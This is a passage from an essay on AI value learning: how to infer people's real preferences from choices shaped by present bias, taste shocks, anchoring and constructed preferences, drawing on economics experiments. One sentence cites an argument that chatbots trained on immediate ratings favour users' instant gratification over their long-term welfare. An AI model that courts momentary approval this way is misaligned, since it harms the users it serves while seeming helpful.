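The benefit depends on having the right model of the bias. When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as noisy, the estimates could be worse than if the learner had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior beliefs. For example, a person who can only plan a few steps ahead may take a small nearby reward without considering a larger one further away. A learner that assumes noise will conclude that the larger reward can't be much better. The learner often did better than this if it knew the type of bias but not its strength, or if it mistook one form of short-sightedness for another. But it needed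 a precise model to learn more from biased behaviour than from rational behaviour.

All of these people were simulated, because testing this approach on real people would require knowing what they truly value. Researchers could find that out only by making assumptions about the same biases.

### Asking before the temptation arrives

A learner can also look for evidence not yet affected by the bias. In *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, Milli (2022) imagines a dieter who hides biscuits at the back of a cupboard and sometimes eats them anyway. A robot that took each lapse as a sign of what the dieter wants might move the biscuits to the kitchen table to help.

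Milli uses a model by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer in which a person first chooses a menu and later chooses an item from it. Each item x has a commitment utility c(x), which is its value when nothing else is on offer, and a temptation utility t(x). At the table, the person picks the item with the highest c(x) + t(x). Beforehand, they value a menu A at

U(A) = max [c(x) + t(x)] − max t(x)

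where both maximums run over the items on the menu. Suppose that salad has c = 5 and t = 0, and cake has c = 2 and t = 4. A menu with only salad is worth 5. If the menu has both, the person eats the cake and the menu is worth 6 − 4 = 2, so they would rather go to a restaurant that doesn't serve cake. If cake had a temptation of only 2, they would eat the salad, but the menu would still be worth only 5 − 2 = 3, because resisting has a cost.

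What people eat depends only on the sum of c and t, and Milli proved that no number of such choices can separate the two. A learner can separate them by asking which of two menus a person prefers. Ten items make 1,023 possible menus, but the value of each depends only on the item the person would pick and the item that tempts them most. The menus therefore fall into at most 55 groups of equal value, which the learner can rank by asking these questions. For n items, the number of questions grows roughly as n² log n, or n log n if an approximate ranking is enough.

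This method depends on when the question is asked and on the person's foresight. By taking the long route, Beth in effect chooses a menu without doughnuts. Alice would see no reason to prefer that menu, because she doesn't expect to be tempted. But even Alice could say at breakfast whether she would rather have the café or the doughnut as her only option. The method also assumes that people answer these questions without error, so in practice a system might have to repeat them.

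### From simulated diners to real people

Evans and colleagues assumed hyperbolic discounting. Later researchers allowed other discount functions, but had to simplify something else. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) estimates the discount function from when a person switches between actions, such as spending and investing. It assumes that the learner already knows the rewards, and it tests the method on two simulated problems. *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making* (Cao, Wu and Xu, 2024) aims to help automated investment advisers infer their clients' preferences. It proves that, under certain conditions, a client's optimal plan reveals both the utilities and a general discount function, but its estimation algorithm assumes exponential discounting, which never produces Alice's change of mind.

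Standard practice has changed little. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from sequences of choices, and reports that both fields assume people maximise expected discounted reward.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, assume that people pursue the same rewards throughout a task but look further ahead in some situations than in others. They fitted this model to data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated motorway. On held-out episodes, it correctly predicted the person's next action 64.7% of the time in the road-crossing task and 71.8% in the overtaking task, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method.

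This is good evidence that limited foresight helps explain what people do. It is weaker evidence about what they value, since the rewards Kim and colleagues inferred were consistent with those from the standard method. A model that predicts behaviour better may also be worse at inferring goals. Milli constructed a small example in which one model of a person makes the observed behaviour four times as likely as another model, yet gives a lower probability to the person's true goals.

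The most harmful biases may also be the hardest to detect. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers who tended to overlook certain objects on the road. They estimated a tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. Hitting a parked car is so harmful that the simulated drivers usually paid attention to parked cars despite the bias, so the bias had little effect on their driving.

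Language models partly solve the problem of having no known preferences to check inferences against, because researchers can tell them what to value. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave models 24 different sets of priorities and had them play three games that set private gain against the interests of others and the environment. They inferred the models' preferences together with their discounting, short-sightedness and lapses. The inferred preferences broadly matched the instructions, and a model of behaviour fitted to one game had some success in predicting choices in the others. Preferences measured with standard questionnaires and economic tasks did not predict play consistently. Predicting choices in a new situation is a better test than agreement with observers. However, instructing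 a model to care about something may not give it a preference like a person's.

Most of this work also assumes that a person's way of choosing stays fixed over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points this out about Evans and colleagues and others who model human error. After eating enough doughnuts, Alice might learn to plan like Beth, and a learner that still treated her as naive would then misread her detours.

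### Why side with the long run

Even a perfect model of Alice would only describe how her utilities and her discounting combine to produce her choices. Saying that she really prefers the café requires treating the utilities as her preference and the discounting as a distortion. There are several reasons to do so.

In the simplified example, Alice ranks the café above the doughnut at every step until she reaches the shop door. This is a general feature of hyperbolic discounting. If two rewards are g steps apart and the nearer one is d steps away, their discount weights differ by a factor of (1 + k(d+g)) / (1 + kd), which approaches 1 as d grows. From far enough away, a hyperbolic discounter therefore ranks options by their undiscounted value. The person actually holds that ranking for most of the time before the choice.

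People themselves also favor their long-run preferences. Beth walks two extra steps to keep her later self from changing her lunch plans, and Milli cites studies in which people used commitments to eat better, save more, stop procrastinating and smoke less. It is harder to think of people who take such steps to make sure they give in to temptation.

Another reason is that people's choices depend on the conditions in which they make them. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) contrasts revealed preferences with considered ones, meaning what people would choose with adequate information, better options and enough self-control. Many social media users complain about the angry tone of online debate and still click on posts that provoke outrage. They may be giving in to impulse, but they may also underestimate the cumulative harm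 or have nowhere better to go, so a model of temptation alone might not fully explain the difference between their complaints and their clicks.

Momentary choices may also cause harm that appears only later. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that training chatbots on immediate ratings favours instant gratification over users' long-term welfare, including their ability to think for themselves and their relationships with other people. A user may rate each answer highly and still be worse off after a year of relying on them.

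These arguments support correcting the bias that makes people abandon their plans, but not all of them support ignoring delay altogether. Someone who discounts exponentially at 15% a day will always take $100 over $110 a day later, and will never regret a plan or try to bind themselves, but undiscounted value favours the $110. A more cautious criterion would remove only the extra weight people give to whatever is immediate. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) models this weight as a factor b, separate from exponential discounting. Removing b alone would restore Alice's plan for lunch without changing the exponential discounter's choice.

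Some developers of chatbot tests have already adopted the long-run criterion. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 250 scenarios in which a user's long-term goal conflicts with something they strongly prefer now. The scenario-writing instructions describe the long-term goal as the user's genuine objective and give the AI a matching objective. The benchmark can therefore measure how well a chatbot serves long-term goals, but its design is based on the assumption that those goals should take priority. Critics who think a person's preferences at one moment have no authority over their preferences at another would dispute that assumption.

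## The view that a changed choice can be a sound response to changed conditions

People sometimes change their minds because they have learned something since making a plan, or because an option has become better or worse for them. The plan and a later choice that contradicts it can then both be right. Arguments for siding with a person's long-run preferences assume instead that something goes wrong between the plan and the choice. A snack experiment that economists often cite as an example of preference reversal shows how hard it is to rule out sound reasons for the change.

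### Fruit next week, chocolate now

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose between fruit and unhealthy snacks, such as chocolate bars and crisps, for delivery at a stated time of day one week later. When the researchers came back, they unexpectedly let everyone choose again. If people asked, the researchers denied knowing their first choices.

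In advance, 99 of the 200 chose fruit. A week later, only about 34 did. Almost all the switches were away from fruit. About 70 of the 99 who had planned on fruit switched to an unhealthy snack, while about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit.

Read and van Leeuwen explain this by present bias, in which a person multiplies the value of everything later than the present moment by a factor b. Suppose a healthy option, fruit, brings 25 units of benefit at once and 200 later, an unhealthy one, chocolate, brings 100 at once and 100 later, and b is 0.5. A week ahead, all the benefits are still to come, so fruit is worth 112.5 and chocolate 100, and the person plans to eat fruit. At the moment of eating, fruit is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and chocolate 100 + 50 = 150, so the person chooses chocolate instead.

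The researchers also varied hunger, by visiting either just after lunch or late in the afternoon. Each of the four groups had 50 people:

| Hungry when planning | Hungry when eating | Planned on fruit | Took fruit (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 22% | 8% |
| No | Yes | 44% | 12% |
| Yes | No | 56% | 18% |
| No | No | 74% | 30% |

People whose hunger was about the same on both occasions also moved away from fruit, so the rival explanation, that people plan on a full stomach and forget how hungry they will be, can't fully explain the change. But passing hunger affected the plans too. Among people who were going to be hungry when the snack arrived, those who were hungry while planning chose fruit half as often as those who were not. A learner that relied on plans over final choices would still be influenced by how hungry people were when they planned.

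### Breaking a plan without inconsistency

Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, show that people with no present bias could behave in the same way. Suppose that the unhealthy snack is better for someone by 1 unit on 80% of days. On the other 20% the person feels gorged, and the healthy snack is better by 5 units. If they can't tell a week ahead which kind of day it will be, they should plan on the healthy snack, because on average it is better by

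0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2

When the day comes, they should switch to the unhealthy snack 80% of the time. Their values are the same, but they now know how they feel. This is an example of a taste shock, a change in circumstances or feelings, unknown when a plan is made, that alters how good each option is.

These numbers can roughly reproduce the Amsterdam results. If 38% of people don't know in advance how they will feel and 62% do, then about 50% will plan on the healthy snack (all of the 38% and a fifth of the 62%). On the day, 20% will choose it. About 30% will have switched to the unhealthy snack, and nobody will have switched the other way. (Strack and Taubinsky put the switchers at 38%, but a fifth of the uncertain group would feel gorged and keep to the plan.)

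The counterexample works because a choice shows which option is better on the day but not by how much. Suppose that the unhealthy snack is better by a on a fraction p of days, and the healthy one is better by c on the rest. Planning on the healthy snack makes sense whenever

(1 − p) × c > p × a

An observer who sees only choices can estimate p, but not a or c. Unless p is 1, some value of c is large enough to justify the plan. In Amsterdam, about 29 of the 99 people who planned on fruit kept to it. If all 99 were alike and uncertain, their plans made sense as long as c was more than 70/29, or about 2.4, times a. That is plausible, because chocolate can be very unappealing to someone who already feels sick. But if some of the 29 simply like fruit every day, c must be a larger multiple of a to justify the other people's plans.

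Strack and Taubinsky's main theorem extends this reasoning to more than two options. It applies when the options lie along a line, such as the amount of work to do on Monday, and the person's preferences on the day are single-peaked, meaning that the person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Any choice between two options meets this condition. The theorem also assumes that the person is never indifferent on the day, and that the researcher has observed the full ranking made in advance. Under these conditions, the data refute time-consistent choice if and only if the person ranks some pair of options one way in advance and is certain to rank them the opposite way when the time comes. If a person who planned to do half the work on Monday sometimes revises this upwards and sometimes downwards, the revisions can't refute consistency,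 even if most of them are downwards.

If the researcher has observed only part of the advance ranking, a cycle of preferences can also show that the person's values are inconsistent over time. Suppose someone prefers option 4 to 2 and option 1 to 3 in advance, and on the day always prefers 2 to 1 and 3 to 4. No consistent set of values could produce all four preferences, even though no single pair has reversed. Strack and Taubinsky know of no study of revised plans that contains either kind of contradiction. They also give the researcher an unrealistic advantage by assuming he or she knows exactly how often the person will have each ranking on the day.

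The same problem affects estimates of the size of present bias. In one of their examples, a person plans to do half of a task on the first day but then chooses to do 45% on average when that day comes. The usual analysis puts b at 0.82 or 0.67, depending on how quickly extra effort becomes unpleasant. Other assumptions about what the person learns between the two decisions fit the same data exactly, with values of b from 0.15 to 8.17. A value above 1 would mean that the person gives the present too little weight.

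*Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2019) shows that finishing tasks at the last moment doesn't distinguish time-inconsistent people from consistent ones. Someone with an unpredictable schedule may sensibly wait for a quiet afternoon and, if none comes, have to do the task on the last day.

Strack and Taubinsky published the final version of their paper in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* in 2026, with the same central result, and no direct reply seems to have appeared. They argue that revised plans are weaker evidence of inconsistent preferences than researchers had assumed, but they don't claim that people are consistent. In most studies, people who revise their plans tend to move towards immediate gratification, and Strack and Taubinsky think this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

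### Pricing the snack

Researchers can do better if they measure how strongly a person prefers each option. They need a second good whose value the taste shock doesn't affect, such as money paid at a later date. Suppose the researcher asks, both a week ahead and on the day, how much of a later payment the person would give up to get the snack they prefer. On 80% of days the person would give up $1 for the unhealthy snack, and on the other 20% they would give up $5 for the healthy one. On average, the healthy snack is worth $0.20 more to them than the unhealthy one. A time-consistent person would give up the same $0.20 for it in advance. If the person would give up $1 in advance, the healthy snack has lost value as the moment approached, and taste shocks can't explain why.

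This only works if a dollar is worth as much to the person when they are hungry as when they are full. The researcher also has to know how the value of money rises with the amount, which is easier for small sums. The payment should be far enough in the future that nothing the person learns between the two decisions changes what it is worth to them. Large sums are less suitable if the person might lose a job in the meantime. Work due in a year could serve the same purpose as money. Strack and Taubinsky think that an experiment by Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin plausibly meets these conditions, because it asked people how much they would want to be paid later for doing unpleasant work.

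Whether this matters in practice depends on how large taste shocks are. If some people revised their plans more than others only because they were more present-biased, the same people should do so every time. In a food experiment by Sally Sadoff, Anya Samek and Charles Sprenger, the correlation between people's tendencies to switch to unhealthier food on two occasions was only 0.2 to 0.33. If each occasion reflects a lasting tendency plus error, as in the model of survey answers, the correlation is itself the share of the variation explained by lasting differences between people, or 20% to 33%. Strack and Taubinsky instead square the correlations and conclude that the share is 4% to 11%. On either estimate, most of the variation comes from something else, though some of that may be carelessness rather than taste shocks.

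Other evidence favours present bias. Brownback, Imas and Kuhn (2023), in *Time Preferences and Food Choice*, found that a two-question measure of how much people focus on the present strongly predicted their food choices in a field experiment. Taste shocks alone do not obviously explain this link. Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, had workers divide tedious tasks between two weeks, first two days ahead and then just before starting. Present bias was far greater when the decision was certain to take effect than when it only might. A taste shock such as tiredness should make people want to postpone work in either case.

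### Changing plans about an annoying noise

If new information leads people to revise their plans, they should do so even when nothing tempts them. Casari and Dragone (2015), in *Choice Reversal without Temptation*, tested this with students in Bologna, who had to listen to an unpleasant noise for 20 minutes on one of three dates, spaced two weeks apart. On the first date, the students ranked all three. Two weeks later, those who had not yet heard the noise ranked the two remaining dates again. The basic payment was the same for every student and every date.

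An impatient person should want to put off hearing the unpleasant noise until the last date, and should still want to when asked again. This is true of both exponential and hyperbolic discounters, who give less weight to an unpleasant experience the later it comes. Of the 161 students who completed the experiment, only 11 ranked the dates this way, while 107 wanted to listen immediately. Of the 90 who ranked the dates a second time, 46 reversed a preference in some way: 37 violated stationarity, 35 time invariance and 20 time consistency. Each of the 46 violated exactly two of these conditions, as in Halevy's result. These results would be hard to explain for researchers who equate reversal with temptation.

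Casari and Dragone suggest that the students were uncertain how unpleasant the noise would be on each date. They compare the students to a farmer who plans to sow a high-yield crop, learns before spring that the year will be dry, and switches to a hardier one. Of the 114 students, 44 offered money for the right to revise their ranking later. This supports the explanation, since such an offer makes sense if they expected to learn something useful.

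The experiment gives stronger evidence that impatience is not the sole cause of changed choices than that the students had sound reasons for them. Only 22% of the 90 students violated time consistency, about the same as the average share who changed their answer to a repeated question in Jenke and King's surveys, so some of the students may have answered carelessly. Temptation may also have influenced some, because 13 of the 20 who violated time consistency had ranked the second date above the last and then asked to wait. Someone who hates waiting for the noise but also hates starting it might do this.

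Reversals toward the more patient choice are harder to attribute to temptation, because present bias predicts the opposite switch. In the four studies in *An Investigation of Time Inconsistency*, Sayman and Öncüler (2009) found that people may plan to take a smaller, earlier reward and then, once it is available, decide to wait for the larger one.

### Finding out what one likes

People also change their choices while they are learning what they enjoy. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2019) model a person who learns how rewarding each option is by trying it. A robot tries to help, but it sees only the person's choices, not the rewards. People who would do better on their own don't always do better with the robot's help, because the outcome also depends on how much their choices reveal about the rewards they have received.

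Someone who repeats a lunch after enjoying it and switches after being disappointed shows an observer how each meal went. A learner that treated the switches as noise, or discarded them as unstable, would lose this information. It would also give the person's first, uninformed choice as much weight as one made after twenty lunches. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) suggests that people's consistency in laboratory experiments may partly depend on how well they can discover their preferences in an unfamiliar setting.

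People may also stop learning too soon. Suppose a new café serves a good lunch on 80% of days and their usual café does so on 60%. If people give up on the new café whenever their first lunch there is bad, 20% of them will go back to the usual café permanently. Their preference will then be stable but not robust, because they wouldn't keep it if they knew how often the new café serves a good lunch.

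### Wanting a mixture

Another innocent reason for change is a wish for variety, as with the wine drinker who doesn't want wine two days running. People may also balance one part of a meal against another. In *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money*, Danzer and Zeidler (2024) had 73 students at a canteen in Bavaria choose lunches both a week ahead and on the day. On the day, they chose less healthy main dishes than they had planned but healthier desserts, and the healthiness of the whole meal didn't change significantly. A learner that looked only at main dishes would have found a reversal that largely disappears when the whole meal is counted. But balancing doesn't explain everyone's choices, since students who declined an offer to bind themselves to their plans showed present bias within single categories of food.

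A plan can also be less reliable than a later choice when people overestimate how much variety they will want. Read and van Leeuwen cite an earlier study in which people choosing snacks in advance predicted they would want more variety than they did when the time came. Suppose someone orders five different snacks for the week and then swaps three of them for their favourite. The swaps may be better evidence of what they enjoy than the original order.

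Some people vary their answers on purpose. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked people the same questions several times, either far apart or in a row. Before the questions in a row, they told people that each would be repeated. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) reports that 71% of participants still changed some of their answers to these questions, which forgetting can't explain. Almost all the changes were on questions where neither option was clearly better.

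In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) let people leave a choice to chance. Most did so on most questions, even when the value of one option varied widely. This is a problem for the softmax rule, which treats an even split between two options as a sign that they are equally valuable. If someone is happy to toss a coin between a bet and any sure payment from $6 to $10, a softmax learner would infer that the bet is worth exactly $6 and also exactly $10.

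It isn't clear how often people vary their answers because they want a mixture. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to separate the possible explanations and found that ordinary variability in choice explained most mixtures, while a taste for mixing explained few. If so, most changed answers on hard questions are closer to the random errors that softmax assumes.

### Learning what a choice depends on

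If changed conditions can justify a changed choice, a learner should find out how a person's preferences depend on the circumstances before deciding whether to give any of them less weight. Representing this dependence in the softmax rule only requires replacing r(c), the value of an option c, with r(c, s), its value in the circumstances s in which the person chooses.

A learner that didn't account for s would see the snack eater choose the unhealthy snack on the day 80% of the time. With β = 1, it would infer that this snack is better by about 1.4 units, although the healthy one is better by 0.2 on average. A learner that recorded whether the person felt gorged would find two perfectly stable preferences, one for each kind of day.

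In supermarket data on meat and vegetables, *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* finds that shoppers' preferences differ between meal times and other times of day, but finds no significant difference between 2020 and 2021. A learner that pooled purchases from all hours could mistake this regular daily pattern for inconsistency.

A system that chooses a snack on the day only needs to know the circumstances, but one that orders a week ahead also needs to know how much better each snack is on the days when the person prefers it. The person's choices won't show this if they always pick the same snack on the same kind of day. The system could ask how much they would give up to avoid the wrong snack, as in the experiment with delayed money.

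A learner can't take every circumstance into account. Ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the person is hungry, tired or at work, make 1,024 combinations, and most people will never face the same choice twice under most of those combinations. If each combination could have its own unrelated preferences, no choice would ever contradict another, and the learner couldn't use one day's choices to predict the next day's. It therefore has to assume that only a few circumstances matter, or that each circumstance affects many choices in similar ways.

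Conditioning on circumstances also doesn't show which circumstances are good reasons to choose differently. Strack and Taubinsky's model treats whatever a person prefers on the day as better for them that day, so a craving justifies a cigarette just as a heavy meal justifies choosing fruit. Many smokers would disagree about the cigarette, but a learner that discarded every changed choice couldn't tell the two cases apart, because it would lose the evidence that one change follows a craving and the other a heavy meal.

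## The view that preferences are made in the asking

Explanations based on error, bias or changed conditions all assume that people already have preferences when someone asks about them. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, argues that people often build a preference while answering, from whatever considerations stand out at the time. He borrows a story about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the third umpire is the best model for important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices, such as choosing a job, a home or a surgical treatment.

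Part of Slovic's evidence is that people weigh the same considerations differently when the method of asking changes. In one experiment, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other groups saw the two programmes with one figure missing and filled in the figure that would make them equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. In another experiment, 41% of participants chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. His explanation is that choosing prompts people to look for good reasons, and there are nobler reasons for wanting clean air, while pricing makes them think of what computers cost.

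One could reply that people do have a preference and that one of the methods distorts it. In an analysis of reversals between safe and bold bets, Slovic and two colleagues traced nearly two thirds to people overpricing the bold bet. These people priced the bet at an amount of money they would choose over the bet itself. The term "overpricing" treats choices as the standard, but Slovic notes that it doesn't imply that choices express the true preference.

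### Prices from a social security number

The best-known evidence for constructed preferences comes from Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*. They showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. For each product, they asked students whether they would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so the students had a reason to be honest.

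The digits have nothing to do with the value of a keyboard, but they acted as an anchor, a starting number that pulls later estimates towards it. Students with above-median numbers offered between 57% and 107% more, depending on the product, than students with below-median numbers. The correlations between the digits and the prices ranged from 0.32 to 0.52, so the digits accounted for about 10% to 27% of the variation in what people would pay. These are some of the average prices:

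| Students, by social security digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

The relative prices were much more orderly. Over 95% of students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. In every fifth of the class, the keyboard's average price was between 1.6 and 2.3 times the trackball's.

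Ariely and colleagues explain this with the example of a student whose number ends in 25. She might accept any price from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one, so her preferences don't settle whether to buy the average wine for $25. If she says yes, for whatever reason, then the rare wine must be worth more than $25 too, and she prices both accordingly. She then treats each answer as a precedent for the next. Someone who remembers all their earlier choices and wants to be consistent can avoid ever contradicting themselves, even if the first choice was arbitrary.

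### Nine prices for an unpleasant noise

The students might have relied on the digits because they had never used the products. To rule this out, Ariely and colleagues played a piercing noise to 132 people and asked how much payment they would need to hear it again. Some people first considered a hypothetical offer of 10 cents and others an offer of 50 cents. Everyone then set prices for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the noise, three times each. Those who had started with 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, and those who had started with 10 cents asked for 40. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, in much the same proportions. Over the nine trials, the two groups' prices showed no sign of converging.

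The first anchor's effect also persisted after later anchors. In another experiment, 44 students heard three different noises and considered offers of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in that order or the reverse. For the third noise, students who had started with the 10-cent offer asked for 45 cents, even though they had just considered 90, while those who had started with 90 asked for 63.

Ariely and colleagues also ran auctions in which groups of six to eight students bid for the chance to earn money by listening. Bids within each group drew closer over nine rounds, but groups with different anchors stayed apart. People who can see one another's answers may therefore come to agree on a value that depends on where their group happened to start.

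Researchers dispute how strong these effects are. Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated part of the work and, according to the summary *Maniadis, Tufano, and List (2014) on Anchoring Effects* (2015), found effects roughly half as large. In the Data Colada research blog post *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argue that these results are consistent with the original ones and that the replicators were wrong to report a failed replication. Other experiments with slightly different procedures have found moderate, weak or non-significant anchoring. The threefold price gaps in the classroom are therefore a poor guide to the usual size of the effect. But even a small effect matters for value learning if it persists through all of a person's later answers.

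### Consistency through practice

Preferences can also become more stable through practice alone. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, had 39 students make 12 choices, each among three microwave ovens that differed in price, capacity and power. The students then rated all six ovens in the study. In 60% of their first six choices, they picked an oven they later rated below another on offer, compared with 49% of their last six. They also chose faster and became more confident about how much each feature mattered.

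Picking at random would have contradicted the ratings about 67% of the time, so the students started only slightly better than chance and were still far from consistent at the end. Their last choices were closest in time to the ratings, which may partly explain why those choices matched the ratings better.

Confidence was a poor guide to consistency. In another experiment, 84 students practised with unpleasant noises before making the choices that counted. Those who practised on choices with an obvious right answer were later surer of their preferences than those who practised on difficult trade-offs, but no more consistent.

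Practice could make people consistent in two ways. It might help them discover how much they already care about a feature such as an oven's capacity. Or they might settle on a weighting of the features, or on a simpler rule such as buying the cheapest, and then stick to it. Researchers can test which is happening by starting people from different arbitrary points. If practice uncovers an existing preference, people's answers should converge. In the noise experiments, the answers did not converge, at least within nine trials.

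Slovic reports that preference reversals between bets disappeared in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This is weak evidence that people discovered preferences they already had, because the penalties gave them a reason to make their answers agree whether or not they had learned what they wanted.

### Changing the set of options

In 2008, On Amir and Jonathan Levav examined whether preferences that people learn in one context carry over to another. They used the attraction effect, in which a decoy makes one option look better. For example, a shopper might be choosing between two laptops, one with a faster processor and the other with more memory. Adding a decoy, a third laptop that is as slow as the second but has less memory, makes the shopper more likely to choose the second.

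A shopper who always sees such a decoy can choose consistently by picking whatever beats it, without deciding how much speed to give up for memory. According to Shen and Liu (2016) in *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences*, Amir and Levav's participants learned to use the decoy as a cue and remained unsure how much they cared about each feature. Their preferences were therefore unstable when they faced a different kind of choice.

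Shen and Liu's own experiment had the opposite result. They gave 51 students a choice between two options in each of six product categories, and gave 49 others the same choices with a decoy added. After a five-minute break, both groups saw the original two options plus a compromise between them, which people tend to pick when they are unsure what matters to them. The students who had seen decoys picked the compromise 31% of the time, compared with 47% for those who had practiced without them and 49% for a group with no practice.

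Shen and Liu conclude that the decoys helped students learn how much they cared about each feature, and that this learning carried over. But the experimenters chose which option each decoy would favour. If the decoys created the weights students later gave to the features, a preference can survive a change of context and still be arbitrary.

Neither result is secure. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less* cites several failures to replicate context effects, including the attraction effect. Researchers also disagree about how long constructed preferences last. Shen and Liu cite one study that found they could last for years and another, by Simon and colleagues (2008), that found they faded within minutes.

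### Why a new context is a harder test

Asking a question repeatedly can create the stability that the repetition was meant to detect. In the earlier example, people's lasting views and their errors each have a variance of 4, so the question's reliability is 0.5. If a random anchor in the first question adds a further variance of 4 that persists through every later round, reliability rises to 8/12, or 0.67, even though the share of variation that comes from people's own views falls from half to a third.

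Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items to detect non-attitudes, and varying the wording of equivalent items to detect constructed preferences. Varying the context is the harder test, because a cue that is present only once is less likely to produce the same answer twice. Suppose robust preferences survive a change of context 85% of the time and other answers survive 55% of the time. Each answer that survives would raise the odds that the preference is robust by about 55%, compared with 6% for each repeated answer in the earlier example of habits and recurring temptations. Surviving four independent changes of context would multiply the odds by nearly 6, while four independent repetitions would multiply them by about 1.2.

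However, a new context may not undo the effect of an earlier one. The students who heard three noises got a new offer with each new noise, but their prices still reflected the first offer. A better design gives different people different irrelevant starting points and compares their later answers. This shows how arbitrary a group's answers are, though not which members were most affected.

Another option is to change the method of asking. Ariely and colleagues had 90 students say how much they would want to be paid to listen to longer noises, with three digits of their social security numbers as the anchor. The students then ranked the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test. Students with high numbers had asked for $5.76 on average and those with low numbers for $3.55, but the anchor had no significant effect on where they ranked the noise. A learner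 with both the prices and the rankings could infer that the difference in price did not come from how unpleasant the students found the noise.

Ghafouri and colleagues also list agreement with related attitudes as a sign of a genuine preference. But the wine and keyboard prices show that answers can also agree because they share an arbitrary starting point, so agreement alone is not enough.

### Whether there is a preference to recover

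The economist Robert Sugden goes further than Slovic. In 2016, he, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux criticised economists who treat a person as an inner rational agent, with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts them. If those economists were right, a researcher who knew the distortions could remove them and recover the agent's preferences. Sugden and his colleagues object that nobody has explained what psychological process would give the inner agent preferences that don't depend on context. Suppose a diner chooses whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. Even with unlimited attention, intelligence and self-control, the diner might prefer whichever was in front, and there would be no error in reasoning to correct.

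This view is a serious objection to methods like that of Evans and colleagues, which infer a fixed utility from biased choices. A model that assigns each food a utility will estimate that utility even if the diner doesn't have one. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it. Slovic also quotes David Krantz's suggestion that people may have nothing to maximise, because they can't measure their many goals on a single scale.

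The experiments don't show that people construct every preference when asked. Nearly all the students preferred the keyboard to the trackball whatever their social security number, and the student in the wine example would refuse to pay $60 for the average bottle whatever she had answered before. *The Synthesis of Preference* argues that many real-world preferences are inherent or stable and that laboratory experiments may exaggerate how often people construct them. Hoeffler and Ariely, for instance, used noises in one experiment because they wanted something the students had no experience with.

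A constructed preference may also express real concerns. The people who chose clean air but put a higher price on the computer presumably cared about both, even if they had no settled view of how much one was worth relative to the other. Ghafouri and colleagues say constructed answers give partial information about which considerations a person weighs. They recommend improving the questions and interpreting such answers cautiously, but excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight. A learner could also record a range, such as $5 to $30 for the average wine, rather than treating any price within it as the person's true valuation.

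Some of the researchers Slovic cites want to help people construct their preferences more carefully. They compare the designer of a valuation survey to an architect who builds a defensible statement of value, rather than an archaeologist who uncovers one. But the philosopher Douglas MacLean sees a difficulty for doctors who leave medical decisions to their patients, because a doctor who explains and frames the options helps create the preference that is supposed to guide the treatment. A system that asks people what they want has the same problem, because they may keep giving the answer that its first question suggested.

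## The view that no moment's preference has authority over the others

A person can sincerely want one thing today and just as sincerely want another ten years later. Some philosophers and economists think neither preference has authority over the other, and that a preference doesn't gain authority by lasting longer. If they are right, a learner could perfectly distinguish lasting preferences from momentary ones and still have no basis for choosing which to serve.

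### Fifty years of saving Venice

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines someone who works for fifty years to save Venice and pays regularly into a preservation fund. Throughout, this person's two strongest desires are that Venice be saved and that they be one of its saviours. Then they develop a new passion and stop caring about the city. Parfit asks whether they still have a reason to pay.

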